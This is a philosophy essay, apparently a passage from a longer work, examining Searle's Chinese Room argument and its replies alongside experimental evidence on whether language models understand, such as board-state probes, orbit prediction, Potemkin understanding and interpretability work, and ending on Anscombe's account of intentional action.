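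Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. He also finds it hard to believe that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce something that does.

But something can be true of part of a person without being true of the person. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them. So even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, part of him might. Searle replies that the part of him that handles Chinese is nothing like the part that understands English, because it has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program were enough for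 understanding, his stomach would understand too. This comparison is weak because, although someone could label what goes into a stomach as questions and what comes out as answers, the answers wouldn't keep fitting the questions when the questions changed.

David Cole offers a better response, the virtual mind reply. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle's height or his breakfast. A single program might even produce answers in Chinese and Korean that express different memories, including a statement in Korean that the speaker knows no Chinese. Cole argues that if anyone understands Chinese here, it is a mind that the running program creates, distinct from both Searle and the whole system.

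The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that such a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the consciousness of the person doing the work. Cole's examples show only that we couldn't rule out a second mind by asking Searle whether he understands Chinese. That is enough to damage Searle's argument, even without proof that this program produces understanding, because he claims to have shown that no program could do so by itself.

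### Giving the computer a body

Defenders of the robot reply agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think a computer with a camera and arms could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this view with an example from Stevan Harnad, comparing a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, so the learner needs some contact with things outside the dictionary.

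Someone who gives this reply can accept all of Searle's premises and deny only that they apply to the robot, on the grounds that it has more than syntax. Similarly, someone could accept premise 4 and deny that a robot, or even the refund system, only processes data. The refund system has no camera, but whether it receives the line "no delivery recorded" depends on what happened to a parcel.

Searle says the robot reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to work with and still understands none of them.

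Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head was the wrong sort of connection between its symbols and the world. That doesn't rule out other connections. If a state can be about something because of its causes or its history, as Dretske and Millikan thought, nothing inside the system has to know about the connection. Searle rejects such theories because he ties meaning to consciousness, so his answer to the robot reply depends on a view about consciousness that the thought experiment doesn't support.

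The robot also raises the question of who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside, following his rules and unaware of the destruction. It concludes that he isn't guilty because he isn't the agent. He surely isn't guilty, but Davidson could give a different reason. Searle intentionally wrote down the symbols, and this caused the destruction, so perhaps he destroyed Tokyo by accident, as the naval officer who wanted tea sank a ship. An ordinary computer has nobody inside it who acts intentionally, so the room, which always contains an agent, is a poor guide to whether machines act.

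### Copying a brain

In the brain simulator reply, a program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. According to the reply, anyone who denies that the program understands would also have to deny that the speaker does. This directly challenges the premise about syntax, because it implies that the right formal structure is enough for understanding.

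Searle finds this reply odd coming from believers in artificial intelligence, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagines a man operating a set of water pipes whose connections each correspond to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows a program to open and close the valves, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, the simulation copies the order in which neurons fire but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

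But some simulations do what the original does. For example, an artificial heart pumps blood. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is another instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Wetness depends on more than organisation, but perhaps understanding doesn't. Searle can't use the rainstorm to show that understanding does, since that would assume that understanding is more like wetness than like pumping.

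Zenon Pylyshyn raised a harder problem for Searle. He imagined surgeons gradually replacing someone's brain cells with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The patient would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, she would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when, but that doesn't refute Searle, because a man can go bald without the loss of any particular hair making him bald. Searle's view also implies, however, that the patient could lose all her understanding and still tell her friends that nothing had changed.

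Paul and Patricia Churchland question whether we should trust our intuition that the room understands nothing. They imagine someone in a dark room who waves a magnet, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The theory is correct, but he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. A man with a rule book is also extremely slow, and Dennett thinks this matters because intelligence requires responding in time. Tim Maudlin disagrees. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right, so the slowness gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that the room understands nothing, but no reason to think that it does.

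### Other minds

We usually judge whether other people understand us by what they say and do. According to the other minds reply, we should apply the same standard to a computer that behaves as well as a person does. Proponents of the reply don't contradict any of Searle's premises, but they challenge the evidence for his premise about syntax by asking how he knows that the room lacks the understanding he attributes to people.

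Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He says understanding can't be computation and its output, because these can occur without it. But his critics deny that they can, so his answer works only if we already accept the Chinese Room argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection can favour understanding only if understanding affects behaviour. If a system without understanding could behave in all the same ways, it is unclear why understanding evolved. Searle could reply that selection works with the materials available, and perhaps nerve cells can produce the right behaviour only by producing understanding, while other materials can produce it without understanding. That is possible, but then we could no longer explain why understanding is useful just by pointing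 to what people who have it can do.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's programmers wrote their rules by hand, whereas the refund system's model got its rules from training. If we put a language model in the room, most of the rule book becomes an enormous table of numbers. Searle would convert each Chinese character into an integer, multiply and add for a very long time, and then look up which character to write next. He would be no closer to understanding Chinese. He could also do the training by hand, comparing each prediction with the character that came next in some text and adjusting the numbers. This would give him a much better rule book, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

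Searle meant the thought experiment to apply to any program, so learning from data doesn't weaken it. But learning does weaken his claim that whatever aboutness a computer seems to have is only in the minds of its programmers and users. Schank's group decided which symbol stood for a restaurant, but engineers have to investigate what the numbers in a language model do, because nobody decided what each one stands for. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dretske's theory seems to allow for aboutness in artificial systems that learn.

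Some of Searle's critics also agreed with him about Schank's programs but not about networks that learn. The Churchlands and Andy Clark thought hand-written rules for sentences were the wrong design and that networks of simple, brain-like units might do better. Language models are networks of this general kind. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that their success suggests language can be learned from data by prediction. Searle could accept this, because his imaginary room also uses Chinese perfectly.

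### Looking up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a machine that behaves intelligently but isn't intelligent, meaning it has no thought or reason. He begins with every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, so a large team could in principle pick out those that form a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

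When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The judge types another sentence, and the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three sentences. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge asks. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

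An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly. This is a good reply to anyone who offers that claim as a definition. But someone who treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence can ignore the machine, since it couldn't exist in a universe like ours.

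*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses arithmetic to argue that the Chinese Room can't work like Block's machine. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers, so the rule book has to contain general methods for adding rather than a list of sums. This isn't an objection to Block's machine, which only has to handle an hour of conversation, and only finitely many sums fit into an hour. But it does correct a common description of Searle's room, found in *Representation in large language models* (2025), in which the man uses a look-up table. The correction doesn't undermine Searle's argument, because the man could carry digits and add columns in Chinese without knowing that he was doing arithmetic.

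*Representation in large language models* also observes that accusing a language model of parroting its training text amounts to describing it as a learned look-up table. If the refund system worked only that way, Block would deny that it was intelligent. But his argument doesn't support premise 4. He expects that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence will then be its own. Block shows that the inner workings matter, which leaves open whether some kinds of data processing are enough.

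### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It doesn't know English and can't see the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But one day the woman at the other end writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't help her, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

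*Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate by it. A system that learns only from the form of messages never encounters these intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn meaning. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes a similar thought experiment by Bender, in which someone who doesn't know Thai, or even its alphabet, sits in a library of Thai books. She might eventually learn to produce suitable replies, but Bender thinks she would never understand the language.

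Searle's room behaves perfectly, but the octopus eventually fails to pass for a human, which makes the octopus argument easier to test and to answer. The octopus has read only what two islanders wrote. One that had read a large part of the internet would have read about bears and sticks many times, and current language models can give sensible advice about both. If Bender and Koller reply that good advice isn't enough for understanding, the bear example no longer supports their argument, which then depends on the same intuition as Searle's.

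One can also object to the premise about intentions. Nobody directly observes another person's intentions. Children infer them from words and circumstances, and text describes many circumstances. Defining meaning in terms of intentions leaves open how much of the missing context a learner could reconstruct from text.

Finally, Bender and Koller's claim concerns systems trained only to predict text. Lupyan notes that such models are poor at conversation, and that the public took little interest in GPT-3 until OpenAI trained it further and released it as ChatGPT. That further training used human ratings, which gave the model some information about what people wanted. So even if Bender and Koller are right about pure text prediction, their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the refund system.

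### What "understand" might mean

A clerk who understands a refund policy can apply it to a new case and explain it to a customer. She probably also has an inner model of parcels, payments and the relations between them, which she can use to work out what would happen if a lost parcel turned up later. There may also be something it is like for her to grasp the policy. The ability, the model and the experience usually occur together in people, so we rarely need to ask which of them we mean by "understanding", but we do need to ask in the case of the Chinese Room, where they don't all occur together.

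If understanding is an ability, the man in the room lacks it. If someone passed in a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would write a reply instead of leaving. But as Searle describes it, the whole room can answer any question about a story, and it could explain its answers if asked in Chinese. So the room understands stories in at least this sense, and premise 4 is false in principle. A particular data processor may still lack the ability, but we would have to test it to find out.

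If understanding requires an inner model, whether the room understands depends on its rule book. Block's list of conversations contains no model of restaurants that the machine could use to work out a new answer. Schank's script contained a crude one, and by "understand" Schank meant that his program could build a chain of causes representing what happened in a story. That is a modest standard, but Searle's argument doesn't show that a program couldn't meet a higher one. To tell whether a particular program does, we would have to examine how it works, and Searle's description of the room leaves out most of the details we would need.

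The argument is strongest if understanding is a conscious experience. Searle clearly has no experience of grasping the Chinese stories, and it is hard to believe that the room has one. This may be why so many people find the argument convincing even after hearing the systems reply. But as the virtual mind reply shows, Searle's lack of the experience doesn't prove that nothing else has it. Premise 4 rests mostly on our reluctance here to believe that a rule book and some paper could be conscious, and we might have felt that reluctance without the story about Chinese.

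This experience also seems to matter less in ordinary life than the ability does. Someone can feel that a proof makes perfect sense and then find she can't use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you are asked "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answer 12, but you consciously experience hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this happened every time, and you always answered the actual question correctly, people would have little reason to say that you misunderstood them.

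### The link with consciousness

Searle's later connection principle holds that a state is about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious. Terry Horgan draws a similar lesson from the Chinese Room, arguing that original intentionality requires inner states whose conscious character is itself directed at something. Philosophers call this kind of view phenomenal intentionality. On such a view, the symbols in a computer that isn't conscious can't be about parcels, whatever causes them and however the computer uses them.

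Because of the word "potentially", Searle can allow that a sleeping clerk still has beliefs, since they could become conscious thoughts. The word also helps a defender of the four-premise argument, who can use "understands" in the single sense the argument needs, to mean being able to grasp something consciously. Premise 3 is then compatible with the sleeping clerk, and premise 4 remains plausible to anyone who doubts that a refund program could ever be conscious.

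The main argument against the connection principle is that some thought seems never to become conscious. When a fielder catches a ball, his brain seems to keep track of its speed and direction, but he couldn't become aware of the calculation if he tried. The savant Daniel Tammet reports that colours show him the next digit of pi, yet an unconscious calculation probably produces both the colour and the digit. Searle can say that such processes are just events in the brain, and that we call them calculations only in the way we call a lawn thirsty. But psychologists can explain a fielder's mistake by saying that his brain represented the ball as slower than it was, and we don't explain anything a lawn does by what it represents. If such explanations are true, some states are about things even though they couldn't become conscious.

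Larry Hauser objects that Searle might understand Chinese in the room without being aware of it. Searle concludes that he really understands nothing because that seems obvious to him. Unconscious understanding seems unlikely here, since Searle could make so little use of it in an emergency such as a fire, but Hauser is right that introspection isn't a perfect test. Dennett similarly complains that Searle confuses getting meaning from symbols with getting consciousness of meaning from them.

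Even if the connection principle is true, premise 4 needs a reason to think that no pure data processor could be conscious. The 1980 argument was about understanding and aboutness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't directly support Searle's later conclusion about consciousness. Searle called it an empirical question whether materials other than brain tissue could produce consciousness. Chalmers thinks the right organisation alone might be enough. If that is also an empirical question, the Chinese Room thought experiment can't settle premise 4.

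## Evidence on whether language models understand

According to premise 4, no system that only processes data understands anything. A single counterexample would refute this, but it can't be proved by finding programs that don't understand, however many there are. Successes in experiments on language models therefore matter more to the premise than failures. But whether a success is a counterexample depends on whether understanding is an ability, an inner model or a conscious experience, and a test for one of these may show nothing about the others.

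### A board inside the model

In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on such lists. As Beckmann and Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the model reliably produced legal moves. It did so even after an opening that begins a quarter of all possible games and that Li's team had kept out of training, so it wasn't just repeating games from its training data.

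Li's team then tested whether the model represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a separate small program, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity as if a disc had changed colour. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

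This is good evidence of an inner model, at least in a modest sense. Unlike Block's lookup machine, the network contains something that corresponds to the board, changes as the game goes on and affects the next move.

A year later, Keyon Vafa and other researchers described a model that gave good directions without a coherent picture of the streets. They had trained it on taxi routes, and the street map its directions implied made no sense, though a passenger on an ordinary trip would have had no reason to suspect this.

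### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, but Newton could also calculate the force on the planet and apply the same law to new problems.

They simulated ten million sequences of positions of planets around a sun and trained a network to predict the next position. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

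F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already represented orbits by masses and distances should have needed only a few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, this one still predicted the rest badly.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, its answers fitted Newton's law every time.

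Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with Othello. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that represents a game by its board should treat those orders alike when it learns something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, trained their models on a few labelled games, and checked whether the models gave matching labels to other games that had reached the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708.

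This doesn't contradict what Li's team found, because a model may use a representation of the board only to choose its next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced frequently had the same legal moves as the correct one. The model seems to have recovered about as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

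If understanding requires an inner model, that model presumably must also work for new questions. A clerk who understands parcels can use what she knows to answer an insurance question no customer has asked before. By this standard, the orbit model does not understand gravitation, and it is doubtful whether the Othello models understand the board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit model's failure to choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. It never fully learned which positions were close together, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

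Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up. It then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces as well, they had to restrict it to the most recent positions. Newton's law shows why this might help. If r₁ is a planet's previous position relative to the sun, r₂ its present one and r₃ its next, and the time Δt between them is short, then approximately

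r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ − (GM r₂ / |r₂|³) Δt²,

where M is the mass of the sun. The last two positions give the planet's velocity, the final term is the pull of the sun, and nothing earlier matters. A model that receives a long stretch of an orbit can simply continue the curve. One that receives only the latest positions has much less of a curve to continue, so it does better to calculate the force.

Liu's group already knew Newton's law, and they helped their model find it by building in the assumption that only the recent past matters, but they didn't build in the law itself. Both their model and the one that failed in 2025 only process data. Since theirs arrived at Newtonian forces, the 2025 failure can't have been due to data processing as such.

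### Defining a rhyme scheme and then failing to rhyme

The language model GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered that the words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

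"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. If a language model can go wrong in ways that no human does, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept.

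Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often language models fail to apply concepts they can define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it had to classify examples, write an example of its own and edit one. The failure rate was 0.40 for both writing and editing. It was 0.55 for classifying, but on a doubled scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

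This evidence mainly concerns understanding as an ability. If a clerk could recite the refund policy but got it wrong in two of every five letters she wrote about it, her manager would doubt that she understood it. But the comparison with people is less secure than the figures for the models. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood these concepts would not make such mistakes. This seems right for rhymes. For the psychological biases, though, the models were judged by whether they agreed with experts about posts from an internet forum, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with an expert about whether a stranger has committed it.

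Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. This failure had therefore nearly disappeared from some models by the time the results came out, but other failures remained. DeepSeek-R1 still got about half of the editing tasks wrong, and o3-mini did poorly on a different test, which involved marking its own answers to exam-style questions. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

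Even if the figures had stayed the same, they would support premise 4 only weakly. The models classified examples better than chance and wrote good ones more often than not, which more naturally suggests a patchy ability than the zero understanding Searle attributed to computers.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think the question "Does it understand?" is too coarse for language models. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a system connects. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which a network reaches its output.

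Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred when the input named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, or showed a picture of it. The pattern reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the pattern affects the output.

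At the next level, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a system connects concepts into facts. It may permanently store a fact during training, such as Marie Curie being a physicist, or track one that changes, such as the colour of a disc in a game of Othello.

Principled understanding, the highest level, connects many facts under one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113, as a clock does with 12. For instance, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got nearly all the new sums right.

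Nanda's team worked out what had changed. The network had come to represent each number as an angle, so that 113 steps made a full circle, and to add two numbers a and b by adding their angles. It then gave each possible answer c a score that depended on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the angles go round the circle. The score is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well, so the network added up the scores for five different values of k. Wrong answers that do well for one value do badly for others, and only the right one does well for all of them. Nobody had given the network this method.

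Large models also contain methods that work for new cases, but they combine them with much cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one set of steps to estimate that the sum is around 92 and another to compute that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines a route that favours sports in general with one that leads from Jordan to basketball. In tests of logic, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

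Beckmann and Queloz say that language models use a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They conclude that the models understand some things in some ways, but that we shouldn't trust them as we would trust a person who gave the same answers, because we can't tell from a right answer which mechanism produced it.

One sceptical reply is that any program that predicts text well must contain some pattern that varies with whether a text is about bridges, since such texts differ from others, and that this doesn't make the pattern itself about bridges. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the pattern in Claude also controls what the model outputs about the bridge, and that training may have given it the function of representing the bridge. The claim about function depends on a theory like Millikan's, which a sceptic may reject.

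Another reply compares the Othello board to a jet stream in a climate model. An expert could find the jet stream in the model's numbers, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. On this point, the evidence favours Beckmann and Queloz. Later work showed that the Othello model represents each square in a simple form, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that changing one square in this representation changes the model's moves to match. The board that Li's probes found was therefore in the model, not just in the researchers' interpretation.

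The pocket calculator is a harder case for Beckmann and Queloz. It too follows a general rule instead of a list of sums, yet hardly anyone would say it understands addition. They could answer that Nanda's network learned its rule, while engineers built the calculator's rule into it. But a new machine given a copy of the network's finished method would add exactly as the network does without having learned anything. A better answer would be that understanding a rule involves being able to do more with it, such as explaining it, noticing when it doesn't apply or using it to solve a different kind of problem. Nanda's network can do none of this, so it is a weaker example of understanding than Beckmann and Queloz suggest. Large models can do some of it, but it is much harder to trace how.

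### What a model can put into words

Most of what happens in a human brain never reaches speech or deliberate thought. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed a similar division. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal states that the model is ready to put into words if asked. To find them, they measured how much each state tends to raise the probability of each possible output word, averaged over many contexts. Averaging filters out states that affect the output only by accident in one particular text.

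The researchers call what they found the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary invited by Anthropic, that it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer of the network. But it seems to matter a lot for reasoning. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained first 9 and then 7. When they asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, it contained "spider", although the answer was only "eight". When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model answered "six", as Au recounts in *Inside AI's mind*.

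In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the language of the passage and the franc, not the peseta, as the currency before the euro. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish.

So one internal state can serve several purposes, including answering questions the passage doesn't raise. Vafa and colleagues looked for such reuse in their orbit model and didn't find it. The evidence of reuse also partly supports the sceptic, because it shows that a model can continue a text fluently without relying on the state that its answers about the text depend on. According to the Chinese news report *AI开始有意识了吗？* (刘, 2026), Claude still produced fluent text and answered multiple-choice questions when the researchers removed the J-space altogether, but its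 performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

Unlike the others, these experiments might even bear on understanding as a conscious experience. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory that the brain has a global workspace, a network that takes in a few pieces of information at a time and makes them available to the rest of the brain. They hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having information about it enter this workspace. If they are right, a machine that only processes data could be conscious, provided it processes the data in the right way.

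But they don't conclude that Claude is conscious in the way humans are. Information enters the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, and so far there is only partial evidence that the J-space works like this. The brain's workspace also stays active by sending signals in loops, while a language model passes signals in one direction for each token and loops only by reading back the text it has written. Claude also lacks a body and lasting memories of its past.

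Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, that experiments on language models are very hard to control and that the work will probably never go through peer review. The unfalsifiability objection has some force against conclusions about consciousness but much less against the swaps, since the model could easily have kept answering "eight".

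Searle would reject global workspace theory as an account of experience. He could accept every result about the J-space and still say that the results only show how a program distributes symbols. No experiment of this kind could count against premise 4 for someone who shares his view.

### Games without instructions

Behavioural evidence is strongest when the tasks are ones a system can't have memorised. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, infer its goal, work out how the game responds to moves, and plan. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, and the scoring compares the system's efficiency with that of people. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

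*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey written shortly before the full benchmark came out, concluded from the gap between human and AI performance on an early version that AI systems could not learn on their own. Beckmann and Queloz had similarly thought that language models were better at applying principles learned in training than at finding new ones while solving a problem.

The low score from March 2026 describes only the systems of that time and could soon be out of date. According to the survey, scores on the first version of this benchmark stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, and then rose fast. What a high score would show matters more for premise 4.

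If understanding is an ability, working out the goal of an unfamiliar game and how to reach it is a large part of what we mean by understanding the game, so a high score would be more than a symptom of understanding. Anyone who counts a score below 1% as evidence against understanding should also count a high score as evidence for it.

On the other conceptions of understanding, a high score alone couldn't settle whether the system understands. It would make Block's lookup machine an unlikely explanation, because nobody could have listed the right moves for games the system had never encountered. But there are many possibilities between a list of answers and a good inner model. The system might have built a model of each game, or it might have combined many rough strategies that work well in games of this type. A high score wouldn't show which, just as good taxi directions didn't show that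 the system giving them had an accurate map. Researchers would have to look inside the system or change the task so that only one of the explanations predicts success.

It is also risky to draw conclusions about other abilities from these games. When a person masters a strange game in a few minutes, we assume she could also follow a refund policy. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, such inferences rely on what we know about people. And because the games contain no words, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system grasps what "lost" means in a customer's complaint.

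### How much of premise 4 survives

If understanding is an ability, premise 4 is no longer plausible as a claim about all data processors. Language models can already do some of what we would accept as understanding in a person, such as defining a concept and, more often than not, producing a good example of it. Premise 4 rules out even partial understanding, so the models' failures don't make it plausible. But those failures show that we can't infer from a system's success at one task that it understands another.

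If understanding requires an inner model, a modest standard is that the inner model tracks its subject and guides what the system does. The Othello model meets this standard, which would make it a counterexample to premise 4. A stricter standard also requires that the system can use its inner model for new purposes. The swaps in the J-space are the best evidence that a large language model can meet this standard too, but so far that evidence comes mainly from one company's research on its own model.

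A defender could reply that these systems do more than process data, because people who had seen bridges and parcels wrote their training text. But the same would then be true of nearly every language model, including the one in the refund system, so the four-premise argument would no longer apply to it.

The premise is safest if understanding is a conscious experience, or at least requires the capacity for one. None of these experiments shows that any language model has experiences, and the work on the J-space would be evidence of experience only to someone who accepts a theory like Dehaene and Naccache's. But a defender who adopts this conception of understanding has to use it in premise 3 as well, and the experiments do not support premise 3 on that reading.

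This evidence doesn't show that the shop's refund system understands anything about lost parcels, because a model can understand one subject well and rely on crude associations in another. The system's engineers could try a swap like the one with the spider, replacing the internal state that occurs when a parcel is lost with the one that occurs when a parcel is late. If the system then stopped paying refunds and also gave a later delivery date when the customer asked, it would have something like the clerk's grasp of the difference between a lost parcel and a late one.

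## Acting for reasons: whether the reasons a system gives explain what it does

To investigate why the refund system paid, an engineer could alter its internal states and see what changed. The customer is more likely to ask the system. Suppose she writes, "Why did you refund me?", and it answers, "Because the courier has no record of delivering your parcel." If a clerk had written this, we would normally accept it as the clerk's reason.

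According to Premise 2 of the four-premise argument, nothing a system does is intentional unless it comes from states of its own that are about something. This doesn't require anyone to be able to answer such questions. Elizabeth Anscombe connected intentional action much more closely with knowing what one is doing and why. It is difficult to tell whether the reasons a language model gives are true, though the model may seem well placed to meet her higher standard because it can produce reasons for almost anything.

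### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines an intentional action as one to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) separates this sense from two others. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving French fries and we ask why she thinks so, she may cite a sign of it as evidence. If we ask why the lights have gone out, the answer may be a blown fuse, which is a cause. If we ask why a man walked out of a lecture, the answer may be that he needs coffee, which is his reason for leaving. Anscombe's "Why?" is a request for this last kind of answer.

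Defining intentional actions as those done for reasons wouldn't help much, because a reason for acting is about as hard to explain as an intention. So Anscombe describes cases where the question "Why are you doing that?" doesn't apply. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of a man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weedkiller. If we ask why he is spraying grass killer, he can only say that he didn't know he was. He can still explain why he is spraying the lawn, so he does that intentionally. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep, or when the only answer is a cause rather than a reason. For example, being startled may explain why someone knocked a cup off a table, but it wasn't her reason for doing it.

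Someone who answers "No particular reason" when asked why he did something still accepts the question, just as someone does who answers "None" when asked how much money he has in his pocket. On Singh's reading, a person can therefore act intentionally without acting for a reason.

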